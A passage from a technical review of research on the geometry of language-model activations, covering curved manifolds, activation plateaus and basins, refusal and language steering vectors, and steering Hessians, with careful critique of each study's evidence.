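| Neighbour graph, rescaled link lengths | 68.2% |

The graph with ordinary link lengths comes closest to isolating the effect of following the data, and it gains only 1.7 points over the straight line. Isomap gains 3.7 points. Most of the full method's 6.1-point gain depends on the rescaling, alone or in combination with the graph. Varying the number of neighbours between three and ten times the dimension changed the score by at most 1.3 points, which suggests that the rankings are stable but doesn't show that the ratios are.

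The paper also reports Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the distance between two points with the average distance between their neighbours, when the neighbours are paired to minimise that average. It is positive on a sphere, where neighbourhoods lie closer together than their centres, and negative on a saddle. Professional personas such as teachers and doctors tended to have positive values and fictional characters negative ones, and the difference persisted among points in equally dense regions. However, this curvature doesn't determine the error of a straight edit. A cylinder has zero Ricci curvature because a flat sheet can be rolled into one without stretching, yet most straight lines between its points leave the surface.

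The steering experiment tests more directly whether the distance ratio matters for edits. Xu and colleagues moved from one persona to another either in a straight line or along a smoothed path through the graph. When the ratio is near 1, the two paths coincide, so any advantage of the curved path should appear at high ratios. On 50 pairs from the top quarter of ratios in Llama, the similarity between responses at the same intermediate point rose from 0.58 with the straight line to 0.72 with the curved path. The share of personality-trait changes that went in the intended direction rose from 0.52 to 0.69. On 50 pairs from the bottom quarter, the methods performed about equally. Three human annotators rated the naturalness of the dialogues at 3.82 out of 5 for curved steering and 3.41 for linear steering.

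This is better evidence than a high ratio by itself, because a measurement made before any steering predicted where the straight edit would do worse. The practical threshold that Xu and colleagues suggest, a ratio of 1.2, includes about 60% of random pairs. However, a high ratio may simply reflect a gap between the two members of a pair. A path through recorded personas goes around gaps even if the personas form separate flat clusters, so its success doesn't require a curved surface.

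### Many flat pieces

The clusters suggest a position between one flat space and one smooth curve, in which activations fill many small regions that are each roughly flat but point in different directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted such a description with a mixture of factor analysers, an older statistical method. It models an activation that belongs to piece k as

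h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

Here μₖ is the centre of the piece, the columns of Wₖ are the directions in which activations vary around that centre, and the entries of z are the activation's coordinates along those directions. An activation near a boundary can belong partly to several pieces. Training adjusts the centres, the directions, the noise and the relative sizes of the pieces to make the recorded activations as probable as possible.

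A few flat pieces can approximate a curve closely. Seven equal tangent segments around the idealised weekday circle miss it by at most 0.11 radii, and fourteen miss it by at most 0.026. In each model, Shafran and colleagues used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 pieces with ten directions each. They fitted the pieces to 100 million activations at two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two of Google's Gemma 2 2B. That is more than 50,000 times as many activations as Mabrok had per layer.

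Some pieces were broad and others narrow. One broad piece in Llama covered film and fiction genres. Moving activations towards its centre promoted words such as "thriller" and "comedy". One of its internal directions promoted words related to fantasy, and another promoted words related to television. A narrower piece covered the word "National" in different contexts, with separate directions for sports leagues and political bodies. As the number of pieces grew, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad.

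Larger concepts often spread over several pieces, such as neighbouring ones for happiness and surprise. SAE features can tile a curve in a similar way. A language model judged whether each of 670 pieces shared a theme with each of its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour matched for 61% of the pieces, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. The other 39% had no matching neighbour, so nearness between centres is only a rough guide to which pieces make up a concept.

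The model's answers depended on both which piece an activation was in and where it lay within that piece. In one benchmark, the task is to find the part of an activation that carries a fact, such as which continent a place is on, and to change the answer by editing only that part. On continents in Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7%, against 71.7% for an SAE, and using only the centres of the pieces gave 86%. On another task, which tested the position of the correct multiple-choice answer, removing the directions within the pieces cut the score from 80% to 39%.

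Shafran and colleagues also steered by moving an activation part of the way to a centre:

h′ = (1 − a)h + aμₖ, with a between 0 and 1.

Each edit follows a straight line, but its direction μₖ − h depends on the starting activation h, so no single fixed vector can reproduce all the edits. In Gemma, these edits roughly doubled the median score for expressing the concept in fluent text, compared with SAE features. In Llama, the gain was about a third, except at one of the two layers. Mentioning the concept in the prompt worked better than any of these unsupervised methods. Adding more pieces did not consistently help.

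None of this tests whether the pieces are flat, because the mixture assumes they are. With enough pieces, it can fit separated clusters or a continuous curve equally well. The researchers chose ten directions per piece partly to keep training manageable, and the dimension estimates from the other papers are about twice as high. Still, the mixture shows that steering can depend on the starting point without a map of one smooth surface.

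### Do activations lie on a sphere?

Some steering methods assume that activations lie on a sphere around the origin, so they rotate activations instead of shifting them. This assumption would be exact only if all activations at a layer had the same length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tested this in seven models on ten collections of text. In the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the lengths was typically 10 to 15% of their mean. This variation was low only in the final layer. Gemma's activations were not close to a sphere at all, which the paper attributes to that family's extra normalisation steps.

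Lengths can vary by as little as 10 to 15% without the points lying on a sphere. In a cloud of n independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero and equal variance, the lengths vary by about 1/√(2n) of their mean, which is 15% for n = 22 and 10% for n = 50. Most points in such a cloud lie in a shell around the centre, but only because almost all the volume in many dimensions is far from the centre. The density is still highest at the centre, and nothing confines the points to a curved surface. Real activations are neither centred on zero nor equally variable in all directions, so this cloud is only a reference point.

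The spread in length also limits how much a spherical correction could matter for small edits. A sideways step of a tenth of the activation's length misses the sphere by far less than the natural variation, by the same arithmetic as on the weekday circle. The two become comparable only when the step is about half the activation's length. The same paper found that linear classifiers recognised the tested concepts just as well after every activation was rescaled to the same length, and that classifiers given only the length did hardly better than chance. The direction therefore carries the information about these concepts, but the set of directions could be either flat or curved.

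### Shape and use

All the measurements of shape above are taken before the rest of the network processes the activations. A curve in these activations may reflect only the inputs. If a quantity such as the time of day varies smoothly across a set of prompts and the network responds smoothly to it, the activations trace a curve, even in a network with random weights that has never learned to use the quantity. Later layers may also use only one coordinate of the curve, as with the helix.

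The geodesic ratio can also change when the computation doesn't. For example, squashing a circle of activations to a hundredth of its height and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate leaves the outputs identical. But the ratio between the leftmost and rightmost points falls from 1.57 to almost exactly 1, and the ratio between the top and bottom points rises from 1.57 to about 100. Such changes of coordinates are possible in some parts of a transformer, so a high ratio there does not by itself show that steering should follow the curve. Showing that requires editing activations along both the curve and the straight line, and comparing the effects on the later layers and the output.

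## How far an activation can be pushed before the output changes

Perturbation experiments measure how later layers respond to increasingly large changes in an activation. In trained language models, the response often stays small at first and then rises steeply, so the unperturbed activation sits on a plateau.

### The experiment, step by step

Most of these studies follow the same procedure:

1. Run the model on a short text and record the activation h at an early layer, usually at the last token.
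2. Choose a direction, such as a feature direction, a random one or the direction of another recorded activation.
3. Replace h with a slightly moved version and let the remaining layers run.
4. Measure how far a late-layer activation, or the set of next-token probabilities, has moved from its value in the unedited run.
5. Repeat with larger moves to obtain a response curve.

Many studies rotate the activation instead of adding a vector to it:

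h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · |h| · u

Here |h| is the length of h, and u is the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to h, rescaled to length 1. The activation turns by the angle α and keeps its length. A 20° turn moves it by 0.35 times its length, and a 40° turn by 0.68 times.

Adding a vector usually changes both the length and the direction of an activation, and the two changes do different kinds of damage. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* found that, in the Pythia models, changing the direction raised prediction error more, while changing the length did more harm to subject-verb agreement. Most transformers also rescale the activation before each block of computation, so once the added vector dominates, pushing further in a straight line barely changes the block's update. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Language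 Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* and used circular paths instead.

The measured size of a plateau depends on the threshold and the measure of change. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It can make a steady change look like a plateau, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change in the scores. If two tokens start out equally likely and an edit raises the score of one, the divergence is 0.12 for a rise of 1, 0.43 for a rise of 2 and 1.33 for a rise of 4. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, saw a step-shaped KL curve even when they edited the activation just before the output scores, where no later layers could dampen the edit. They therefore preferred the straight-line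 distance between late-layer activations. By that measure, the plateaus sloped gently instead of being flat.

### Plateaus in GPT-2 and larger models

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, edited activations after the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. When they rotated natural activations in random directions, the KL divergence of the output barely changed until about 40°. The divergence began to rise at once when they started instead from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. The KL measure alone is unlikely to have produced the plateaus, since it was applied equally to both kinds of activation.

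A second result from the same post is less secure. Pushes towards another natural activation took effect sooner than pushes towards an artificial one, which suggested that the model was more sensitive to meaningful directions. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that each direction in the post was the target minus the original activation h, so a push also subtracted part of h. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, the advantage of natural activations almost disappeared. Heimersheim has since noted on the post that he is less confident in this result. However, the correction comes from straight edits, and the post also reported the difference for rotations. A rotation discards any part of the direction along h, so the subtraction cannot directly explain the difference there.

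Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024) moved activations in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's. They tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In trained models, the output typically stayed close to that of the first prompt, changed abruptly near the middle and then stayed close to that of the second. In models with random initial weights, the output changed almost in proportion to the distance moved. The change near the middle became more abrupt as training progressed and was more abrupt in larger models. Two-dimensional slices through OLMo-7B's activation space showed a smooth gradient at first and distinct regions with sharp boundaries later in training.

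The researchers suggest that these stable regions correspond to differences in meaning. In the smallest Qwen2 model, "The house at the end of the street was" gave a sharp step between the endings "very" and "in", while a sentence about a cloud of "mist" or "dust" gave a nearly straight curve. They take the straight curve to mean that both endings share a region. But each curve shows change as a fraction of the total between its two prompts, so its shape doesn't show whether that total was small. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Gemma was an exception to the general pattern, although a later study found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

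If plateaus surround natural activations, researchers can use them to test artificial ones. Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations in GPT-2 from SAE features. One method replaced each active feature with another that was active about equally often. A second method also matched the angles between the strongest feature and the others. As targets, activations from the second method behaved much like natural ones. When a natural activation was pushed toward a target, the late-layer response was steepest at an average distance of 21.7 for these synthetic targets, 20.6 for other natural activations and 26.2 for random ones. The second method did well partly because its activations were closer to the starting point than those from the first.

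Plateaus around the careful imitations of natural activations were about as weak as those around random activations, and plateaus around the cruder imitations were weaker still. So an activation can be a sum of plausible features at plausible strengths and still lack the robustness of a natural one. This matters for steering with SAE features, which produces such sums.

### Where in the network plateaus form

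Shinkle and Heimersheim (*Activation Plateaus*, 2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that produce plateaus, where the output barely changes as the activation moves. They compared prompts that differed only in the last token, and moved between the two activations along an arc. Some pairs produced plateaus, and others produced nearly straight curves. The plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each additional layer between the edit and the measurement. Early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

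Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one kind of block at a time by fixing its outputs at their average over the path. Freezing the attention blocks had little effect, while freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus completely. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks also peaked sharply at the boundary, where more of their neurons switched on or off per unit of distance.

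### Do feature directions break out sooner?

One explanation for plateaus is based on superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature also slightly raises or lowers the readings for others. Theoretical models of computation in superposition need some way to suppress this interference. If language models also suppress it, a push spread thinly over many features should be suppressed as noise, while a push along a single feature should change the output at a shorter distance.

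*Finding features in transformers*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, compared difference-of-means vectors with random directions. It tested vectors from English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female in Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the English–Mandarin test in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. In every case, activations left the plateau at much smaller angles when rotated along these vectors than along random directions. This was a demanding comparison because the random directions were differences between natural activations, which favour the directions in which activations vary most. SAE features mostly behaved like the random directions. For the English–Mandarin vector in Gemma, adding the vectors instead of rotating gave the same ordering.

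Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a push along one feature takes effect sooner than a push of the same size split between two. They edited layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of 30 short web texts and measured the response as the straight-line distance the activation moved at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median response over the 30 texts passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. An earlier attempt with one threshold for all directions had failed because sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70 under one of the measures, so some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost immediately.

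For each pair, they measured the plateau-breaking angles α₁ and α₂ of the two pure directions and the angle α of many mixtures. They then found the exponent p that best fits

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1,

where φ sets the proportions of the mixture. With two equally sensitive directions and an even mixture, this reduces to

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁.

If the exponent p is 2, a mixture of the two directions changes the output at the same angle α as either direction alone. If p is very large, sin α has to be 1.41 times as large for an even mixture, because only the larger of the two components counts. The last column below converts the median exponents into the extra push an even mixture needs.

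| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Optimised for a large response | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random differences of activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

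The difference-of-means row covers 318 nearly perpendicular pairs, drawn from 33 directions for concepts, human languages and programming languages. Its result held in five other models, at later layers, with other measures and thresholds, and when the experimenters added vectors instead of rotating. As they gradually turned the directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

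An exponent above 2 rules out the simplest account of sensitivity, in which the squared response is a quadratic function of the push and p is always 2. The first-order formula gives this result for a small enough push on one input. A quadratic function cannot single out more directions than the activation has coordinates, which is too few if there are more features than coordinates. The random directions gave p close to 2 at comparable thresholds, so non-linearity alone doesn't raise the exponent in every direction.

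The effect is nonetheless small, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect directions weaken it. In a toy network whose features they knew, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, equivalent to an extra push of 12 to 15%. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. The argument is plausible, but the network had two layers, random weights and an unusual activation function, so the size of the correction for a language model is uncertain. Preliminary searches for directions with the highest exponents also found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

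The evidence suggests that difference-of-means vectors break out of the plateau at smaller angles than random directions. In addition to the March result, directions for wealth and gender in Gemma produced a larger response than uniformly random directions on at least 63% of the texts at every angle. The exponents don't show whether principal components break out early, because the formula divides by each direction's own plateau-breaking angle. A principal component could break out very early and still have p = 2. For the same reason, SAE features can break out about as late as random directions, as in the March post, and still take effect slightly sooner than mixtures of SAE features.

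### Basins

Finlayson and colleagues studied circles of activations in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each circle is centred on the origin and passes through an activation of interest. They sent every point on the circle through one or more layers and measured the output's speed, or how far it moves per small change in angle. A basin is a range of angles where the speed is low, with higher speeds on both sides. Adding a second direction turns the circle into a sphere, and the change in the area of a small patch replaces speed as the measure.

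On circles through two natural activations, each activation was typically in its own basin, with a barrier of high speed between them. Pairs of artificial activations matching the mean and covariance of natural ones usually shared one basin. A randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The barriers appeared over several layers, and speeds measured over a single layer showed no clear difference between natural and artificial pairs.

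In dynamical systems, a basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all end up in the same place. Low speed does not establish that a region is a basin. It shows only that a group of layers spreads nearby points less than it spreads others. Finlayson and colleagues have separate evidence that activations move towards the natural regions. The length of a natural activation grows moderately from layer to layer, while artificial ones often shrink at first. After more layers, the growth rates of the artificial activations approach the natural rate, as one would expect if the layers were correcting them. But the growth rate is a single number per layer, and it can become normal while much else about the activation remains abnormal.

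Basins also appeared along steering directions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers plotted the refusal direction, which is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Activations lay in one basin during ordinary answers and in another during refusals. Moving only the first token of the response to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse. The later tokens then fell in the refusal basin without further intervention, because the model continues a refusal once it has begun one. Researchers normally apply a weaker version of this vector at every token.

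For languages, the team subtracted the mean activations of English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia texts at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. On the sphere spanned by the resulting directions, each language had its own basin, and English had the largest. When they rotated activations from the English basin into the Chinese one, the model's most likely next token changed to Chinese.

### Steering from one basin to another

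This suggested a rule for choosing the steering strength separately for each activation. The rule finds the basin that contains the activation, then searches along the steering direction, up to a maximum strength, for the deepest speed minimum outside that basin. It moves the activation to that minimum. If the only other minimum lies in the opposite direction, the activation is probably Chinese already, and the rule leaves it unchanged. If there is no other minimum, which happened for less than 0.5% of activations, the rule uses a fixed strength.

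Finlayson and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 English tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. In the remaining cases, it was punctuation or another neutral token.

| How the strength was chosen | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Web: Chinese | Web: not Chinese |
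|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two means | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| One strength, tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia activations | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Basin rule | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each token, found by trial | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The basin rule's improvement over the tuned strength is statistically significant but modest. It closed about two-fifths of the gap between the tuned strength and the best possible one on web text, and about a tenth on Wikipedia. The paper's headline figures, 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones, are relative changes on the web text. Most of the gain over the original vector came from tuning the fixed strength, a single number. The basin rule needs almost no tuning, however, and it did relatively better on text unlike that used to tune the fixed strength.

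The experiment shows that speed minima are useful for choosing a steering strength, but it is weaker evidence that the basins cause steering to work. A rule that moved every activation to the average Chinese position along the steering vector would also adapt to each starting point, and might do as well without using basins. The test also checked only the script of one token, so it doesn't show whether the steered model would continue in sensible Chinese.

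### Correction, saturation or normalisation

Normalisation is one of several mechanisms that could produce a plateau, but its effect on straight paths can't explain most of what is observed. Between two activations of equal length at right angles, a straight path turns twice as fast in the middle as at either end. After rescaling, an even movement along that path would therefore start slowly and speed up in the middle. Yet Janiak and colleagues used straight paths and found nearly proportional responses in untrained models, and Shinkle and Heimersheim found plateaus on arcs. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found nearly identical plateaus in a version of GPT-2 Large without its normalisation layers, although that version began as an ordinary GPT-2, so its other layers may have learned to do what the normalisation layers did.

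Another possible explanation is saturation: many units in a network respond strongly to changes in their input over some ranges and hardly at all over others. Even a weak effect in each layer adds up. Let x be an activation's position on the way from A, at 0, to B, at 1, and suppose that each layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. This moves positions below one half slightly towards A and those above it slightly towards B. A position of 0.4 becomes 0.35 after one layer, 0.20 after three and 0.03 after five, by which point the slope at the midpoint has grown to 7.6. This matches the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large. The boundary involves more than a single unit switching, though, since Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of switches in the last layer on paths that seemed to cross only one boundary.

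Saturation and error correction are compatible, since a network could use saturating units to correct errors. Correction differs in that later layers remove the edit. Because layers only add to the residual stream, an edit that didn't affect any layer's output would reach the end at its original size. To shrink it, some layers must write an opposing change. Most of the measurements above are relative, so they can't establish that this happens. If later layers passed small edits on unchanged but greatly amplified the jump at the boundary, a curve scaled to the total change would also look flat near the start. A direct test would compare the size of the edit at a late layer with its size when it was made.

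Even if the model does correct errors, the correction may be unrelated to superposition. In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, Lawrence Chan argued that any model that answers correctly and reads features along fixed directions should tolerate small variations, since many similar inputs call for the same answer. Heimersheim replied that the results still required some form of error correction, but agreed that it didn't have to be the kind that superposition requires. The later exponents above 2 are some evidence against purely general robustness, which doesn't explain why features would break out before their mixtures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open another explanation, that later layers return off-manifold activations to a curved manifold without treating any fixed directions specially.

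The evidence therefore best supports the view that training arranges the non-linear units of the feed-forward blocks so that small departures from natural activations change the output less than larger ones do. It is much less certain whether the later layers actively cancel those departures, and whether they do so to protect individual features.

### What plateaus mean for small steering edits

A small edit with no visible effect may be in the right direction but too weak. In a reply to a comment on the March post, one of its authors reported that Qwen3's output began to change at about the angle where the late-layer response rose above zero. The share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80% near 20°. Rankings of steering vectors by their effects at very low strength may therefore be a poor guide to their effects at useful strengths.

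Averaging over inputs can also hide plateaus. Suppose the angle between an activation and the boundary is uniformly distributed from 10° to 30°. A 15° edit then switches the output for a quarter of the inputs, a 20° edit for half and a 25° edit for three quarters. The average effect rises smoothly even though each input responds with a jump. No single edit strength suits every input, since an edit just large enough to move the most distant activations across the boundary pushes the nearest ones 20° past it.

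An edit can have an effect without crossing a boundary. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau. Even where there is one, the response below the threshold isn't zero, so a slight change can still reverse the order of two nearly equally likely tokens. Plateaus are most pronounced when the edit is made in one of the first few layers, as it was in many of these experiments. An edit made halfway through the network passes through fewer layers afterwards, so its effect should grow more evenly with its strength.

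## Measuring how sharply behaviour responds to each direction

Rotating an activation until the output changes tests one direction at a time, and an activation has thousands of directions. A faster method is to use second derivatives at a single point to rank all directions by how strongly the response bends. A few dozen calculations are enough to find the highest-ranked directions. But second derivatives describe only the area immediately around that point. On a plateau, for example, they are small in every direction and don't show where the output will start to change.

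### The steering Hessian

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, applied this idea to steering vectors. They start from a behavioural loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to behave as intended:

L(v) = average over prompts of −log p(y).

Here p(y) is the probability that the model, steered with a·v, gives to a target token y at the start of its answer. For refusal the target is "I", as in "I can't help with that". The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the coordinates of v. If u has length 1, changing the steering vector by s·u changes the loss by about

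s·(g·u) + (s²/2)·uᵀHu,

where g is the gradient, the vector of first derivatives.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the second derivative along its eigenvector. The paper calls the 15 directions with the largest absolute eigenvalues "sharp" and the 15 with the smallest "flat", meaning insensitive.

The chain rule splits H into two terms:

H = a² · average over prompts of [ JᵀSJ + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)·Kⱼ ].

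J is the Jacobian from the activation to the token scores. S is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of next-token probabilities. Kⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of token j's score, and yⱼ is 1 for the target token and 0 for the others.

The first term is the probability-weighted variance of the rates at which token scores change along a direction u. It is large when an edit raises the scores of some likely tokens and lowers those of others. It would remain even if the later layers were linear, because converting scores into probabilities is nonlinear. The second term, the downstream curvature, can be nonzero only if the later layers are nonlinear.

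Azizi and colleagues state that the first term typically dominates. That term doesn't involve the target token, so if this is right, the sharp directions are mostly the ones that change the output most, regardless of the desired behaviour. In one Llama condition, they replaced the single target with two sets of six to eight tokens. The average cosine between the new and old sharp subspaces was 0.61, compared with less than 0.1 for random subspaces and 1 for identical ones.

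### Finding the sharp directions without the whole matrix

Computing all of H for an activation with 4,096 coordinates would take 4,096 products of H with a vector. Lanczos iteration needed only 40. Each product comes from two gradients, taken at slightly different steering vectors:

Hu ≈ [g(v + δu) − g(v − δu)] / 2δ, with δ = 0.01.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a random vector u₁ of length 1 and compute Hu₁.
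2. Subtract the result's components along all vectors used so far, and rescale the remainder to length 1. This is the next vector.
3. Repeat until there are 40 vectors.
4. Write H as a 40-by-40 matrix within their span, and compute the eigenvectors of that small matrix.

Multiplying by H stretches a vector most along the directions with large eigenvalues, so the small matrix captures those directions first. The calculation took about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics processor.

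The iteration is much less reliable for insensitive directions. Thousands of directions may have eigenvalues close to zero, and 40 vectors cannot separate them. In a check on Qwen, the sharp directions had nearly settled after 40 iterations, but the condition number (the largest absolute eigenvalue divided by the smallest one found) kept rising, from 766 after 20 iterations to 1,488 after 80. So the condition numbers in the main results, which range from 50 to 3,727, show that sensitivity is very uneven, but their exact size depends on when the iteration stopped.

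### Removing the sharp part of a steering vector

The main experiments covered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. The four behaviours were positive sentiment, correcting a user's misconceptions, respectful replies to provocative prompts, and refusal of harmful requests. Testing each behaviour at three layers per model gave 36 conditions. Each difference-of-means vector came from 20 pairs of examples, and each Hessian came from 12 prompts at strength 1.

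The 15 sharp directions accounted for 1 to 5% of a steering vector's squared length. For a random vector, the share would be 15/4,096, or 0.37% (0.42% in Qwen, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates). The steering vectors' share was therefore roughly 2 to 14 times that of a random vector. This fits the earlier finding that difference-of-means vectors leave plateaus sooner than random directions do.

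The researchers then subtracted the sharp part. Removing 5% of the squared length shortens a vector by only 2.5% and leaves it with a cosine of 0.975 to the original. They tested the result on open-ended answers in 25 conditions, covering every behaviour except respectful replies, with 50 answers per condition. The cleaned vector beat the original in all 25. The effect was largest for refusal:

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Sharp part removed |
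|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral, one layer | 52% | 68% | 88% |

Keyword matching and a text classifier identified the refusals for Qwen and Llama. The Mistral row uses another language model as judge, because keyword matching missed many of Mistral's refusals. The gains were smaller for correcting misconceptions, between 0.01 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the team repeated the test with 200 answers. The original vector had made the models less honest on this task, and the cleaned vector mostly just reduced that loss.

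The size of these gains depends on a weak baseline. A vector meant to increase refusal lowered it in Qwen and Llama. In a separate comparison at one of the same Qwen layers, the original vector already produced 92% refusal and the cleaned one 100%.

The original vector may also have been too strong. The main test used one strength per behaviour, either 3 or 5. On Llama at strength 3, the next-token probabilities with and without steering differed by a KL divergence of about 19, so tokens typical of one version were around 180 million times less likely under the other. Removing the sharp part cut the divergence to between a quarter and a third of that. Turning down the original vector might have achieved some of the same improvement, so a fairer comparison would scale the two vectors to change the output by the same amount.

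The paper also reports that removing the 15 sharpest directions from the vector reduces the curvature along it by a median factor of 4. This factor is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sixteenth largest, so it compares the upper limits on curvature before and after removal. The original vector would reach the first limit only if it lay entirely along the sharpest direction, but at most 5% of its squared length lies along all 15 together. The actual reduction could therefore be smaller or larger than 4.

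### Do sharp directions reverse the behaviour?

Azizi and colleagues also steered with the sharp part alone. Across the 36 conditions, the model's first token favoured the opposite behaviour on 53 to 100% of the inputs. They conclude that the sharp directions work against the intended behaviour.

The rates are hard to interpret without comparing them with the unsteered model and with random directions. The measure is the probability of the target token minus that of an opposing token, and it doesn't subtract the same difference for the unsteered model. A model that already preferred the opposing token would therefore count as reversed even if the edit did nothing. Random directions also produced rates of 60 to 86% in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 rates for sharp directions are no higher than 86%. The rates of 97 to 100% for refusal in Qwen and Llama are well above that range.

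The test also rescaled the sharp part to the length of the full vector. This made it 4.5 to 10 times longer, because a component with 1 to 5% of the squared length has 10 to 22% of the length. Along a direction u with slope g·u and a large positive second derivative λ, the quadratic approximation predicts that the loss will rise above its starting value once a push in either direction exceeds 2|g·u|/λ. A push that strong would make the target token less likely even if the direction had no connection with the opposite behaviour.

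Longer answers contradict the first-token result for refusal. By the first-token measure, steering with the sharp part at layer 10 of Qwen reversed refusal on 99% of harmful requests. But on 100 harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, the same kind of steering made Qwen and Llama refuse 95 to 97% of the time. The mismatch arises partly because the target token, "I", also begins "I'd be happy to help". One unsteered Mistral answer that complied with a harmful request began this way. At strength 5, steering with the sharp part mostly produced incoherent text. The evidence supports the view that strong pushes along sharp directions disrupt the model, but not that these directions encode the opposite of the intended behaviour.

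### How steering can work without the sharp part

The cleaned vector can still steer because it loses only the 15 most sensitive directions and keeps thousands of others, many of them moderately sensitive. In the median condition, the sixteenth eigenvalue is a quarter of the largest. If the first term of H dominates, each eigenvalue is proportional to the square of the rate at which scores change along its direction, so the sixteenth direction still changes the scores about half as fast as the most sensitive one. Small contributions from many such directions can add up if they push the target the same way on most inputs.

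A small second derivative also doesn't imply a small effect. Suppose only two tokens are likely and an edit raises the target's score relative to the other's by s. If the target starts with probability p, the loss has slope −(1 − p) and second derivative p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, these are −0.99 and 0.0099, so the loss falls at almost the fastest possible rate even though the direction looks insensitive in H. At p = 0.5, the second derivative is about 25 times as large, but the slope is about half as steep. Removing directions with large second derivatives may therefore leave some very effective ones.

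The results for the insensitive part alone don't establish how much it contributes. When it was rescaled, the first token favoured the target in all 1,000 sentiment tests at one Qwen layer, but an edit with no effect would have given the same result if the unsteered model already favoured the target. The refusal direction from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives better evidence. In Qwen, only 0.44% of its squared length lay in the sharp subspace, about as much as expected by chance, yet it produced 100% refusal without any correction.

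No other group appears to have replicated the sharp-removal result. A replication could check how much the sharp directions depend on the 12 prompts, which the paper leaves open.

### The pullback Fisher metric

The first term of the steering Hessian also appears in *FishBack*, where it defines a measure of distance. For one input and an edit δ, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities is approximately

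½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀSJ.

G is called the pullback Fisher metric because S is the Fisher information of the token probabilities with respect to the scores, and J pulls S back to the edited layer.

The metric also identifies the edit that reaches a target with the least total change in the output. Let q be the gradient of a concept score with respect to the activation, and let ρ be the desired change in that score. Minimising ½ δᵀGδ subject to q·δ = ρ gives

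δ = ρ · G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

In practice, G is nearly singular, so the researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it.

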